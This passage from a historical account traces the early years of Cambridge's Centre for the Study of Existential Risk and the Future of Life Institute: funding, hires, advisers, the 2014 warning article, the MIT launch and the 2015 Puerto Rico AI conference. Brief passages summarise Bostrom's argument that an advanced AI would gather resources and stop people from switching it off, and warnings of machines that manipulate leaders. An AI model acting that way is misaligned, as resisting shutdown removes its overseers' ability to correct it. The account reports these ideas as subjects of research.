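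Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager, at first for six to twelve months, while remaining at Oxford. Tallinn's gift paid FHI for part of his time, and FHI used the money to hire part-time staff to take over some of his work. Muehlhauser gave advice and offered the help of some MIRI volunteers. Much of CSER's early practical support therefore came from FHI and MIRI, the two older organisations that Price had hoped to make respectable by association with Cambridge.

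One reader of Ó hÉigeartaigh's post complained that existential-risk groups seemed to spend their time chasing money, and asked why the organisers did not donate it themselves or work as volunteers. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that they were already doing both. Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, negotiating with the university, meeting funders and writing applications. Tallinn was making introductions and had been helping to design the website, which Ó hÉigeartaigh considered a poor use of Tallinn's time. But Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre, and Tallinn was also funding MIRI and FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a centre "probably looks more reputable" if respected academic bodies pay for it than if its founders do.

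The founders were applying the argument from respectability to money. They used a donor's gift that could have funded research to apply for grants, and the first two large applications failed.

Two more donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, came forward in 2014. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their donations funded the same activities for another year, but no research posts.

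### The first lecture and the advisers

On 26 February 2014 Tallinn, Price and Rees gave the centre's first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", in Cambridge's Lady Mitchell Hall. CSER (2014) reported that more than 300 students, professors and members of the public attended. The Cambridge branches of two effective altruist organisations, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, co-hosted the lecture.

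By the following month the centre had 26 advisers, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. There had been eight in June 2012. The newcomers included Stephen Hawking, Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May. Elon Musk had joined by September 2014, when the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* named him alongside Hawking and Tegmark.

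A few of the advisers did substantial work. Bostrom and Dasgupta helped to prepare the European application, and Dasgupta later chaired the centre. When CSER began to recruit in 2015, Dasgupta offered to work with a researcher on the ethics of extreme risks. Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy made a similar offer for a project on responsible innovation, and the conservation biologist William Sutherland did so for a project on spotting new dangers early. Musk's money reached CSER through a grant from FLI. CSER's early announcements mention no similar contributions from Hawking or the geneticist George Church, who probably helped mainly by lending their names.

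The university later credited CSER with a much bigger achievement, the influence of its adviser Dasgupta on the Pope. In May 2014 Dasgupta helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and afterwards urged the Pope to include climate change in his speeches. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* reports that the workshop led to a Vatican report in April 2015, which partly informed *Laudato si'*, the Pope's letter to the Church on the environment, a month later. The university wrote this account for Britain's national assessment of research, which gave it a strong reason to claim influence. Dasgupta had worked at Cambridge since 1992, and at the time of the workshop CSER had an acting manager and no researchers. His conversation with the Pope may well have mattered, but it is hard to see what CSER contributed to it.

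### The grants of 2015

CSER's finances improved early in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on LessWrong, in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, that the centre had had "considerable recent success" in raising money and could now move to "full research operations". On 22 March, CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on a two-year project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Some of the money was tied to particular subprojects, but the rest could pay for researchers who proposed their own ideas. Neither the advertisement nor Ó hÉigeartaigh's post named the funders.

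A larger programme began that October with a three-year grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists Price as the programme's leader and gives its dates as 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. The grant paid for most of the second group of researchers.

On 1 July 2015, FLI awarded £1 million to FHI and CSER jointly for technical and policy research on AI. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, supplied the money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) called it the largest award in a round worth nearly $7 million, which attracted about 300 applicants. The university said the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. It said much less about Cambridge and did not explain how the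 two centres would divide the money.

The FLI grant was a weaker endorsement than a European Research Council grant would have been. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and Musk and Tegmark, who led FLI, were both CSER advisers. FLI did put the applications through academic review, which gave some protection against favouritism. But the founders had hoped to show that scientists with no connection to them would fund this work, and by the end of 2015 they had only partly succeeded. Two public research councils had turned CSER down. In 2014 a third funder had rejected a smaller proposal to fund a researcher modelling the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles. The large grants on record all came from private sources.

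### What "managing extreme technological risk" meant

In 2013 the founders proposed a new science of existential risk. The projects that started in 2015 were about "extreme technological risk", a broader and less alarming phrase. It covered dangers from new technology, including unlikely ones, that might cause a global catastrophe or human extinction.

CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, an advertisement of April 2015, divided the centre's research into two strands. The first was to develop general methods for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, whatever technology they came from. The second was to study particular dangers, and the initial list was likely to include AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering, virus research, biodiversity loss and "systemic risks", in which the failure of one part of a system spreads to the rest. The two-year project and the programme funded by the Templeton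 foundation both belonged mainly to the first strand.

Price's team told the foundation that they would start with a rough model of what studying and managing these risks requires, put parts of it into practice, and improve it by learning from their successes and failures. But it is hard to say what would count as a success, because, as Bostrom had pointed out, people cannot learn to handle existential risks through repeated experience. CSER could only see whether its methods led to smaller changes, such as a laboratory adopting a new safety practice, and hope that these made a catastrophe less likely.

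The work consisted of four main subprojects.

Dasgupta's was about cost-benefit analysis, which governments normally use to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. An analyst adds up the expected gains and losses, giving less weight to those further in the future. If the weight falls by 3 per cent a year, £1 billion of damage two centuries from now counts for only about £2.3 million today, so even a huge disaster can look minor if it is distant enough. The method also works badly for tiny chances of enormous losses, which had been the weak point in Tallinn's argument for taking AI seriously. And economists disagree about how to count people who will never be born if the disaster happens. CSER wanted a researcher to work out these limits, design a better version of the method, and use it to compare extreme risks with other global problems, which might have turned out to deserve the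 money more.

Sutherland's subproject was on horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important. Researchers typically ask many experts what they have noticed and then sort the answers. Horizon-scanning appealed to CSER because a warning is most useful while a technology is still easy to change.

The third subproject made a research question of Price's complaint that scientists avoid subjects that might make them look silly. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) described the hypothesis that the culture of science is "in some ways ill-adapted" to managing extreme risks over the long term. One topic was inductive risk, the principle that scientists should consider the harm a mistake would do when they decide how much evidence to demand. Wrongly dismissing a harmless theory does little damage, for example,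 but a scientist who wrongly dismisses a warning of catastrophe could help to bring it about. The researcher would also consider whether small changes to scientific practice might leave more room for unorthodox ideas.

Doubleday's subproject was about how the people who develop powerful technologies could become more aware of the risks without becoming less inventive. Its researcher would study how earlier technologies had come under control and what different kinds of regulation had contributed.

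These topics suited philosophers and social scientists better than engineers. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) attributed this partly to the reputations and leadership CSER had started with. Price was a philosopher, Dasgupta an economist, and the host a humanities centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

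### The first researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh moved onto Cambridge's payroll in April 2015 and became full-time executive director. Price became academic director. CSER paid for half his time, and he kept his chair in philosophy.

The call for researchers puzzled at least one potential applicant, a LessWrong reader with the username leplen, who could not tell what the three named supervisors had in common. Leplen described them as an economist, a conservation biologist and somebody with a doctorate in geography, and asked which journals would publish the work and what jobs the researchers could expect two years later. Supervision was also a problem, because young scientists normally learn from senior ones in the same field, and a small centre covering every way the human race might die out could not employ a senior person in each relevant field.

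Price replied, through Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the supervisors all wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technology. He expected the researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, and most of them to return to careers in those disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that CSER would arrange outside supervisors where it lacked expertise. A computer scientist, for example, might divide the week between CSER and a technical group. Leplen said this made the job sound "much more attractive".

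Price's plan was a sensible answer to the career problem that had kept young researchers away from AI risk. Researchers who published in ordinary philosophy or biology journals would still be employable if CSER closed, and their articles would introduce the subject to other departments. But they still had fixed-term contracts, and in 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that all of the centre's funding would run out in September 2018 unless it found more.

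CSER made three appointments in the first round:

- Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, arrived from Google in September 2015. He worked on a system for classifying the ways a global catastrophe could happen.
- Yang Liu came from Columbia University that autumn. He had trained in mathematical logic and the philosophy of decision-making, and he studied how an advanced AI should make decisions.
- Bonnie Wintle joined in February 2016 from an Australian centre that analyses biological risks. She had worked on automated tools for horizon-scanning and took over that subproject with Sutherland.

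In October 2015 CSER advertised four more posts, three of them for the Templeton subprojects. Ó hÉigeartaigh most wanted to fill the fourth, for an academic project manager, because he thought the lack of one was holding the centre back more than anything else. Catherine Rhodes, who studied the regulation of biotechnology, took on that work in January 2016. The philosophers Simon Beard and Adrian Currie followed in the spring and summer, and Julius Weitzdörfer joined to study disaster law. By August, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER had grown from one researcher to eight in a year. It was still short of administrators because most of its grants did not allow it to hire any.

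### How much of the work was about AI

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) says that universities including Oxford and Cambridge had created research institutions "to explore the implications of superintelligence". It does not name the Cambridge institution, but if it was CSER, the description is too narrow. CSER's early statements, lectures and appointments show that AI was the most prominent of several dangers but took up a minority of the research.

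CSER always listed AI first among particular dangers, but included others too. When the Future of Humanity Institute advertised the 2014 lecture, it said that CSER would focus on risks caused by people, such as AI, synthetic biology and the unlikely but extreme outcomes of climate change. CSER's April 2015 list had six entries. Rees worried most about biology. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in 2012 that Rees had offered to bet that a biological disaster would kill about a million people within a few years.

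AI featured more prominently in the centre's talks. CSER started a monthly seminar in January 2015, and the first speaker, Marc Lipsitch, discussed experiments on germs that might cause a pandemic. But at least three speakers in the first half of that year dealt with AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015). Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London spoke about AI risk in February, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley spoke about the long-term future of AI in May. In June the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether human-level AI was "looming or illusory". The original list of advisers had lacked such specialists in minds and machines, and Boden's title suggests that CSER was willing to hear from sceptics.

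The appointments are better evidence than the talks, because a post commits a centre for years. Of the seven postdoctoral researchers in place by August 2016, only Liu worked mainly on AI. Rhodes studied biotechnology. The other five worked on general methods, ethics, law or the culture of science, which would apply to a dangerous virus as well as to AI. Two of the ten current research areas Ó hÉigeartaigh listed that summer were about AI.

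The balance was already shifting towards AI. Four of the six further priorities he listed for the coming year involved it: technical safety, policy, autonomous weapons and, possibly, the overlap with computer security. CSER planned to do much of that work jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new AI centre it had helped to create.

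## How FLI was formed and launched in Boston, 2013–2014

In the autumn of 2013, while CSER's founders were waiting to hear from the European Research Council, Jaan Tallinn visited Boston and met people who would soon join him in a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI began in March 2014 as a group of volunteers with a little private money and no paid staff. They did not ask a university to host it.

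### The other four founders

Tallinn was the only one of FLI's five founders already well known for supporting work on existential risk. Two of the others were physicists, and two were doctoral students.

Max Tegmark, who led the group, was a cosmologist and had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2004. He came from Stockholm, where he took degrees in economics and physics before leaving for Berkeley in 1990, according to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a conference biography. The Berggruen Institute's *Max Tegmark* credits him with more than two hundred technical papers and the nickname "Mad Max", partly for his unorthodox ideas. In January 2014 he published his first popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, in which he argued that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure. A professor with a permanent post and that reputation had much less to lose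 by taking up an odd-sounding subject than a young computer scientist did.

Anthony Aguirre, also a cosmologist, taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He had earned his doctorate at Harvard and spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*. His research ranged from the early universe and black holes to the foundations of quantum mechanics.

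Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, was a doctoral student in psychology at Boston University who studied attention in people with autism. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Of the five, her training was closest to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. She later became a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind. In early 2014 she was still a student, so FLI, like CSER, began without an established AI researcher among its founders.

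### How the group formed

Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had known one another since at least 2011, when they worked together on a conference of FQXi, the physics grant-maker that Tegmark and Aguirre ran. Tallinn almost certainly shared his taxi with Huw Price at that conference. CSER and FLI can therefore both trace their beginnings to one gathering of physicists, whose only connection to AI was a talk Tallinn gave.

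By 2013 the three men and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk. Krakovna met Tallinn and Tegmark that autumn, when they visited the Boston-area house she shared with other members of the rationalist community. This account comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR 2017), whose reasoning workshops four of the five founders had attended.

Tegmark gives his account of FLI's founding in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book about AI. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he also thought seriously about what he could do about it himself. While he was travelling to promote *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and Chita-Tegmark stopped at MIRI in California to ask how they could help. Their hosts suggested something much more modest than founding an organisation.

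Aguirre remembers a calmer beginning. He told Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that he, Tegmark and a few others had started thinking about the long-term future and technologies that might transform it. AI was "just starting to work a little bit", and AGI seemed decades or even centuries away. He called the subject "theoretical and pleasantly abstract". He was speaking after AI had become much more capable, which may have made 2014 seem more leisurely than it felt at the time. Still, his account makes it unlikely that the founders thought they were responding to an emergency. They expected to have time to build a field of research before anyone needed its results.

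At about the same time, Aguirre started Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. He reasoned that a group hoping to steer the future should have some idea of what was likely to happen, what would change if people acted differently, and who was good at predicting it. The forecasts helped FLI "surprisingly little", he told Filan. People rarely decide differently because something is 80 per cent likely instead of 70. He found it more useful to turn a vague worry into a question precise enough for events to settle.

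### What Tegmark and Aguirre brought from FQXi

Tegmark and Aguirre had already started one small scientific charity, FQXi, in 2005. They founded it because they thought public agencies neglected the deepest questions in physics, such as why time seems to run in one direction or what quantum mechanics implies about reality. A physicist who proposed to work on such a question risked looking unserious. FQXi's first money came from the John Templeton Foundation, a private American grant-maker that funds work on large questions. In 2006, FQXi gave about $2 million to 30 projects in an open competition.

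At FQXi, Tegmark and Aguirre had bypassed the public funding agencies. They raised money privately, invited scientists to compete for it, and had experts judge the proposals. A researcher who won a grant could still tell a head of department that other scientists had chosen the project on its merits. CSER's founders, whose subject looked as speculative as FQXi's, were applying to public research councils for grants rather than awarding them.

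FLI's founders also borrowed some of FQXi's language. FQXi's stated purpose was to "catalyze, support, and disseminate research" on the foundations of physics and cosmology, especially research that conventional funders were unlikely to pay for. The first aim in FLI's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives". FQXi also ran essay contests open to anyone, and the 2014 question was "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" FLI's mission also included the idea of humanity steering its own course.

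Running FQXi had also given the two physicists practice in organising conferences where people from different fields could talk at length. Aguirre told Filan that FLI began as "a more academic group" and as a convener, a description that fits FQXi equally well.

A grant competition like FQXi's would be of little use to FLI until more AI researchers wanted to work on keeping advanced AI under control. Hardly any did in 2014, whereas plenty of physicists had already wanted to work on FQXi's questions and lacked only the money. FLI also had no money to give away in its first months.

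### A nonprofit run by volunteers

FLI went from a planning meeting to a public launch in about ten weeks. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, students, professors and other local people met at his house in March 2014 to discuss what a new organisation should do. They agreed to pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but their first major goal was to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. FLI was incorporated in May, and a photograph in the book shows the five founders celebrating on 23 May. They launched FLI publicly the next evening.

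FLI is an American nonprofit corporation with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Under this status, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but FLI may not support candidates for office. FLI's own board governs it without needing a university's approval, whereas CSER had to work within Cambridge's rules.

FLI's founding mission was to back work that would protect life and encourage "optimistic visions of the future", among them good ways for people to guide their own path as new technologies and problems arrived. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reproduced the mission a week after the launch. Unlike CSER's name, the mission mentioned no danger, so someone who knew only the mission might not guess that the founders worried about extinction. The cheerful wording made it easier to approach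 AI researchers, who might not want to hear that they were endangering the species. But it was so broad that almost any well-intentioned project would have fitted it, so the choice of projects mattered more than the mission. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide, calls the aim "technological stewardship" in its summary of Tegmark's epilogue.

Tallinn and Matt Wage provided FLI's seed money, and both also donated to CSER. FLI had no salaries to pay, so it could start with very little money.

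Volunteers did most of the work of setting up the organisation, and Krakovna coordinated them. CFAR reports that some came from the Boston rationalist community and others from universities and effective altruism groups. People elsewhere helped too, for example by designing the website. The Future of Life Institute's *Past volunteers* lists eleven people, including Janos Kramar, Jesse Galef and Rafael Martinez-Galarza, but gives no dates, so some may have joined later.

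The volunteers met to propose projects and discuss those under way, and smaller groups then worked on particular ones. One early plan was to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk. A more ambitious one was to bring AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. The founders also invited people to send in ideas for talks, collaborations and research questions, though they expected to use only a few.

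Tegmark recruited the advisers. By May they included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, both of whom Tegmark already knew. When a reader asked why Freeman belonged on a scientific advisory board, Krakovna answered that he was an experienced science communicator and could advise FLI on reaching the public. She said the board was active, with advisers who lived nearby coming to meetings and some of the others helping with projects remotely.

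Another reader asked Krakovna what FLI would add, since MIRI, FHI and CSER already worked on existential risk. She replied that MIRI was concentrating on technical research, and that FLI would do less research than FHI or CSER and more outreach. Its volunteers and its contacts at nearby universities suited it to outreach. The reader objected that FLI would then be promoting other groups' conclusions without checking them, and that four organisations in such close touch ought to be arguing with one another. Krakovna asked what the reader would expect them to disagree about.

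The reader had a point. An organisation that wants to persuade scientists should be able to say which of its claims are in dispute, and the AAAI panel had rejected FLI's central claim, an intelligence explosion, five years earlier. FLI's one good reply was to bring in AI researchers who could check its claims, and its plan to assemble them served that purpose as well as publicity.

### Ties to three universities

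FLI had personal ties to MIT, Harvard and Boston University but was not part of any of them. Tegmark taught at MIT, as did Frank Wilczek, a physicist who had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 and advised FLI. Krakovna was studying at Harvard, where Church was a professor in the medical school. Chita-Tegmark provided the connection to Boston University.

Outsiders easily mistook FLI for part of MIT, because an MIT professor organised its launch and the event took place in an MIT lecture hall. When the Future of Humanity Institute advertised the launch, it called the new organisation "the Future of Life Institute at MIT". The mistake benefited FLI, which gained some of the university's prestige without having to meet its standards for a research centre.

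In return, the founders gave up the ability to create professorships or award doctorates. For researchers to make careers in AI safety, FLI would have to pay universities to employ them or persuade AI researchers who already had posts to take up the field.

### The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

FLI's first public success was a newspaper article. According to Tegmark, Wilczek suggested at the March meeting that they start with an opinion piece that would make AI safety harder to ignore. Tegmark asked Hawking and Russell to sign it with them, although he had not yet met Russell. *The New York Times* and several other American papers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog on 19 April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. *The Independent* in London ran it on 1 May.

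Both versions introduced the subject through the film *Transcendence*, which had just opened. In it, Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives in a computer. The four scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

They began with recent achievements in AI, such as self-driving cars, a computer that had beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and phone assistants that answered spoken questions. The four expected far greater achievements in the coming decades. Since human intelligence had produced everything that civilisation has to offer, people might use a greater intelligence to end war, disease and poverty. Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

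They then described the risks, starting with the nearest. Armed forces were already considering weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. Somewhat later, AI might transform the economy, bringing great wealth and great disruption. In the long run, they saw no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve, because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. They cited Good's argument that such machines could keep improving their own design. Such a machine might outwit financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They concluded that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all.

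The argument from particles resembles the one that Price and Tallinn had based on the brain, and it too leaves open when anybody will build such a machine. The four scientists tried to convey urgency with a comparison. They wrote that if an advanced alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply reply that the lights would be on, yet people were treating AI in roughly that way.

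The comparison is memorable but too strong. The aliens have announced roughly when they will arrive, whereas nobody had a reliable date for AGI. People also cannot affect what the aliens are like, but AGI's designers would have some influence over its goals, which makes early research more worthwhile. The argument requires only a fair chance that AGI will arrive within a few decades. Russell's signature suggested that a leading specialist did not consider the danger absurd.

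Russell was the most important of the four signatories for this purpose because he was the only one who worked in AI. He and Peter Norvig had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which most students learned the subject. The AAAI panel had discounted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, and the other three signatories were physicists, so they were still outsiders to the field.

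The article was less convincing about who was doing the research. The four complained that little serious research on these questions was going on outside small nonprofit institutes, and they named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. CSER had no full-time researchers at the time, and FLI was about a month old and had done no research. Tegmark was also recommending his own organisation, and Hawking and Wilczek each had ties to at least one of the institutes.

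Accounts of the reception differ. Tegmark recalls that Arianna Huffington put the piece at the top of her site, and he credits it with starting a wave of reporting on AI safety that lasted for the rest of 2014. James Hamblin, who interviewed Tegmark for *The Atlantic* that May, had the impression that few people noticed it, and he guessed that this was why it had appeared a second time. He joked that Hawking could publish a warning about computers that also mentioned Johnny Depp, and hardly anyone would care.

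Both may be partly right. *The Independent* put Hawking's name in its headline, and other outlets repeated the warning as his, usually saying little about the other three. Attention kept growing, but the article was only one of the causes. Elon Musk was recommending Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, when he wrote in August that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, Hawking went further and told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Tegmark had an obvious reason to overstate the article's influence, but he was right that it appeared before most of the coverage.

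Much of this coverage, like the reports on CSER in 2012, relied on a famous scientist and a film about machines. The four had invited the comparison by tying their argument to *Transcendence*. But they had also written the argument themselves, so anyone who read past the headline got their reasoning rather than a reporter's summary.

### The launch at MIT

FLI launched publicly with a panel discussion, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", at 7 p.m. on Saturday 24 May 2014 in MIT's lecture hall 10-250. The moderator was Alan Alda, who was best known for the television comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* but had also presented the series *Scientific American Frontiers* and had long experience of getting scientists to explain their work.

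Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed the five speakers and their subjects:

- George Church, who had started the Personal Genome Project, spoke about synthetic biology, the design of new living things or the redesign of existing ones.
- Ting Wu, also a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, spoke about personal genetics. She directed a project that teaches the public about it.
- Andrew McAfee of MIT's Center for Digital Business discussed how digital technology was affecting the economy.
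- Frank Wilczek dealt with AI in the near future and with autonomous weapons.
- Jaan Tallinn dealt with AI in the long term, including the possibility of a singularity.

Three of the five therefore had subjects connected with AI, and together they covered the same topics as the April article. Wilczek spoke about weapons that armed forces might soon use. McAfee spoke about the economy, where he saw both "bounty" and disparity. He and Erik Brynjolfsson had argued in *The Second Machine Age*, published that January, that computers were making society richer while leaving many workers behind. Tallinn spoke about machines that might one day surpass people, as he had in his lectures at Cambridge. The discussion also covered the ethics of AI and, as CSER noted, how scientists could argue for safe technological progress.

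This arrangement partly addressed the AAAI panel's earlier worry that distant catastrophes would distract people from nearer problems. At MIT, speakers discussed weapons and jobs as serious subjects in their own right on the same evening as the singularity. An academic who thought Tallinn's scenarios far-fetched could still have had a reason to attend.

The panel also shows whom Tegmark could call on in the spring of 2014. He had assembled a Nobel laureate, two prominent geneticists, a bestselling writer on the economy and Tallinn, a founder of Skype. All but Tallinn worked at MIT or Harvard. Russell was not on the panel, and none of the five was a professional AI researcher, so none could say from their own research how far the systems of 2014 were from the ones Tallinn feared.

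## How FLI brought AI researchers together, 2014–2015

Seven months after its launch, FLI held a conference on the future of AI that leading AI researchers had helped plan. By July 2015, it was choosing which of them to fund for work on safety.

### How FLI's attention settled on AI

FLI's launch programme in May 2014 covered genetics as well as AI, but AI became the main focus of FLI's work over the rest of the year, partly because of outside events.

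Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July. He argued that a very capable machine, whatever its goal, would usually have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so people would need to know how to control such a machine before they built one. In September *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, an American newspaper for university staff, reported on scholars asking whether AI was a threat. Professors could now read about the argument in a university-press book or a trade newspaper without reading LessWrong.

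AI researchers were also suddenly making fast progress on problems that had long been difficult, such as recognising images and speech. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed much of this progress to deep learning, in which large networks of simple computing units learn from examples. Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general AI, in January 2014.

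Two FLI volunteers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, later contributed much of the first draft of FLI's research agenda. According to the participants' biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), Kramár ran two workshops in Boston in 2014 under a MIRI scheme, then joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser. Mallah, who headed AI research at a software firm, also became a member.

### Planning and paying for Puerto Rico

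The conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. AI researchers who were invited could therefore see that colleagues supported the conference. The nine included Stuart Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The two members from other fields were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

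FLI's people made the practical arrangements. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the money came from FLI and Tallinn, and CSER (2015) described its own support as organisational. CSER still had no researchers to send, but Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and several of its advisers went.

FLI told the public nothing about the conference until it was over, and it admitted no journalists. It said it was applying the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. FLI also promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, which was stricter than the rule requires. It later posted slides from 13 of the 17 talks, but not from Musk's or Hassabis's.

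After the Terminator headlines of 2012, the founders had good reason to keep reporters away. In San Juan, a computer scientist could discuss an intelligence explosion without appearing in a newspaper beside a picture of a killer robot. But without reporters, the discussions, in which people might have changed their minds, left almost no public record.

### Who came

The group photograph shows nearly 80 people. At least ten worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. The founders of Vicarious, an American AI start-up, also attended. The academics included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had sat on the 2009 panel. Lawyers, economists and philosophers came too.

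The older AI-risk groups were well represented. At least six people in the photograph worked at FHI, including Bostrom and Sandberg, and four worked at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

Some important people were missing. Horvitz and Norvig had helped plan the conference, but neither is in the photograph or the booklet of biographies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, are also absent from both. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, did attend.

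### The programme

The organisers began with subjects that nearly everyone could agree were worth studying. On Saturday morning four speakers introduced the main themes: law, economics, the creation of human-level AI, and AI's long-term future. The afternoon session, on jobs and wealth, included talks by Andrew McAfee, who had spoken at FLI's launch, and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had studied which jobs computers might take over. On both Saturday and Sunday the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach.

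On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of Vicarious discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The organisers asked everyone to wait until the afternoon to ask what would happen after that and whether machines would have goals. This was sensible because Good, Price and Tallinn had all discussed the two subjects together, so a listener who doubted that human-level AI was coming could stop before considering whether it would be safe.

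According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, within the lifetimes of the younger participants. People who accept an invitation to such a conference probably take the prospect more seriously than their colleagues do, so their guess is weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote, more cautiously, that most experts thought AGI was "decades away at least" and possibly centuries.

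The most contentious session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was on Sunday afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge were on the panel. They were to consider what an intelligence explosion would probably lead to, whether people could contain the resulting machine, and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. Horvitz and Selman's 2009 report had not mentioned Yudkowsky's institute. Now Selman and Yudkowsky were debating the question in the same session, along with Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the company most openly trying to build AGI.

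Monday morning's session was about law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. Everyone left after lunch.

### What participants said had changed

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the conference, the research behind it and the support for its concerns might together prove "a pivotal moment" for AI. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credited the meeting with an open letter, a list of research priorities and a $10 million donation from Musk. Howie Lempel of the Open Philanthropy Project, which later added to Musk's donation, also attended. His organisation praised FLI for arranging the conference quickly and getting "a decisive result".

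All of these people had either organised the conference or later funded the research that came out of it. On LessWrong, the member who posted *Slides online from The Future of AI* expected and hoped for "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The open letter that AI researchers signed afterwards and the grants they applied for are better evidence of how far their views had shifted.

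### Should FLI have worked with the builders of AI?

FLI invited the founders of the companies that were trying to build AGI to help choose the programme, rather than campaigning against those companies.

FLI had good reasons to involve AI researchers. Hassabis and Russell could answer the AAAI panel's complaint about warnings from outsiders in a way that Hawking and Rees could not. The people building AI systems also knew what those systems could do, and they would have to implement any safety measures. A method for controlling advanced AI would be useless if the people building the AI had never heard of the method or saw its inventors as enemies. Some people were already calling FLI's research agenda "anti-AI", a charge that Russell and Tegmark felt they had to deny in print.

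The scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* were an encouraging precedent, since they too had helped to build what they warned about, but they had no company to run. People who expect to profit from AI have reason to prefer safety research to limits on what they may build, and an agreement that includes them will tend not to go against their interests. Google's chief lawyer was on the panel for the law session, and the organisers put the industry first in one of the session's questions, which was how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers".

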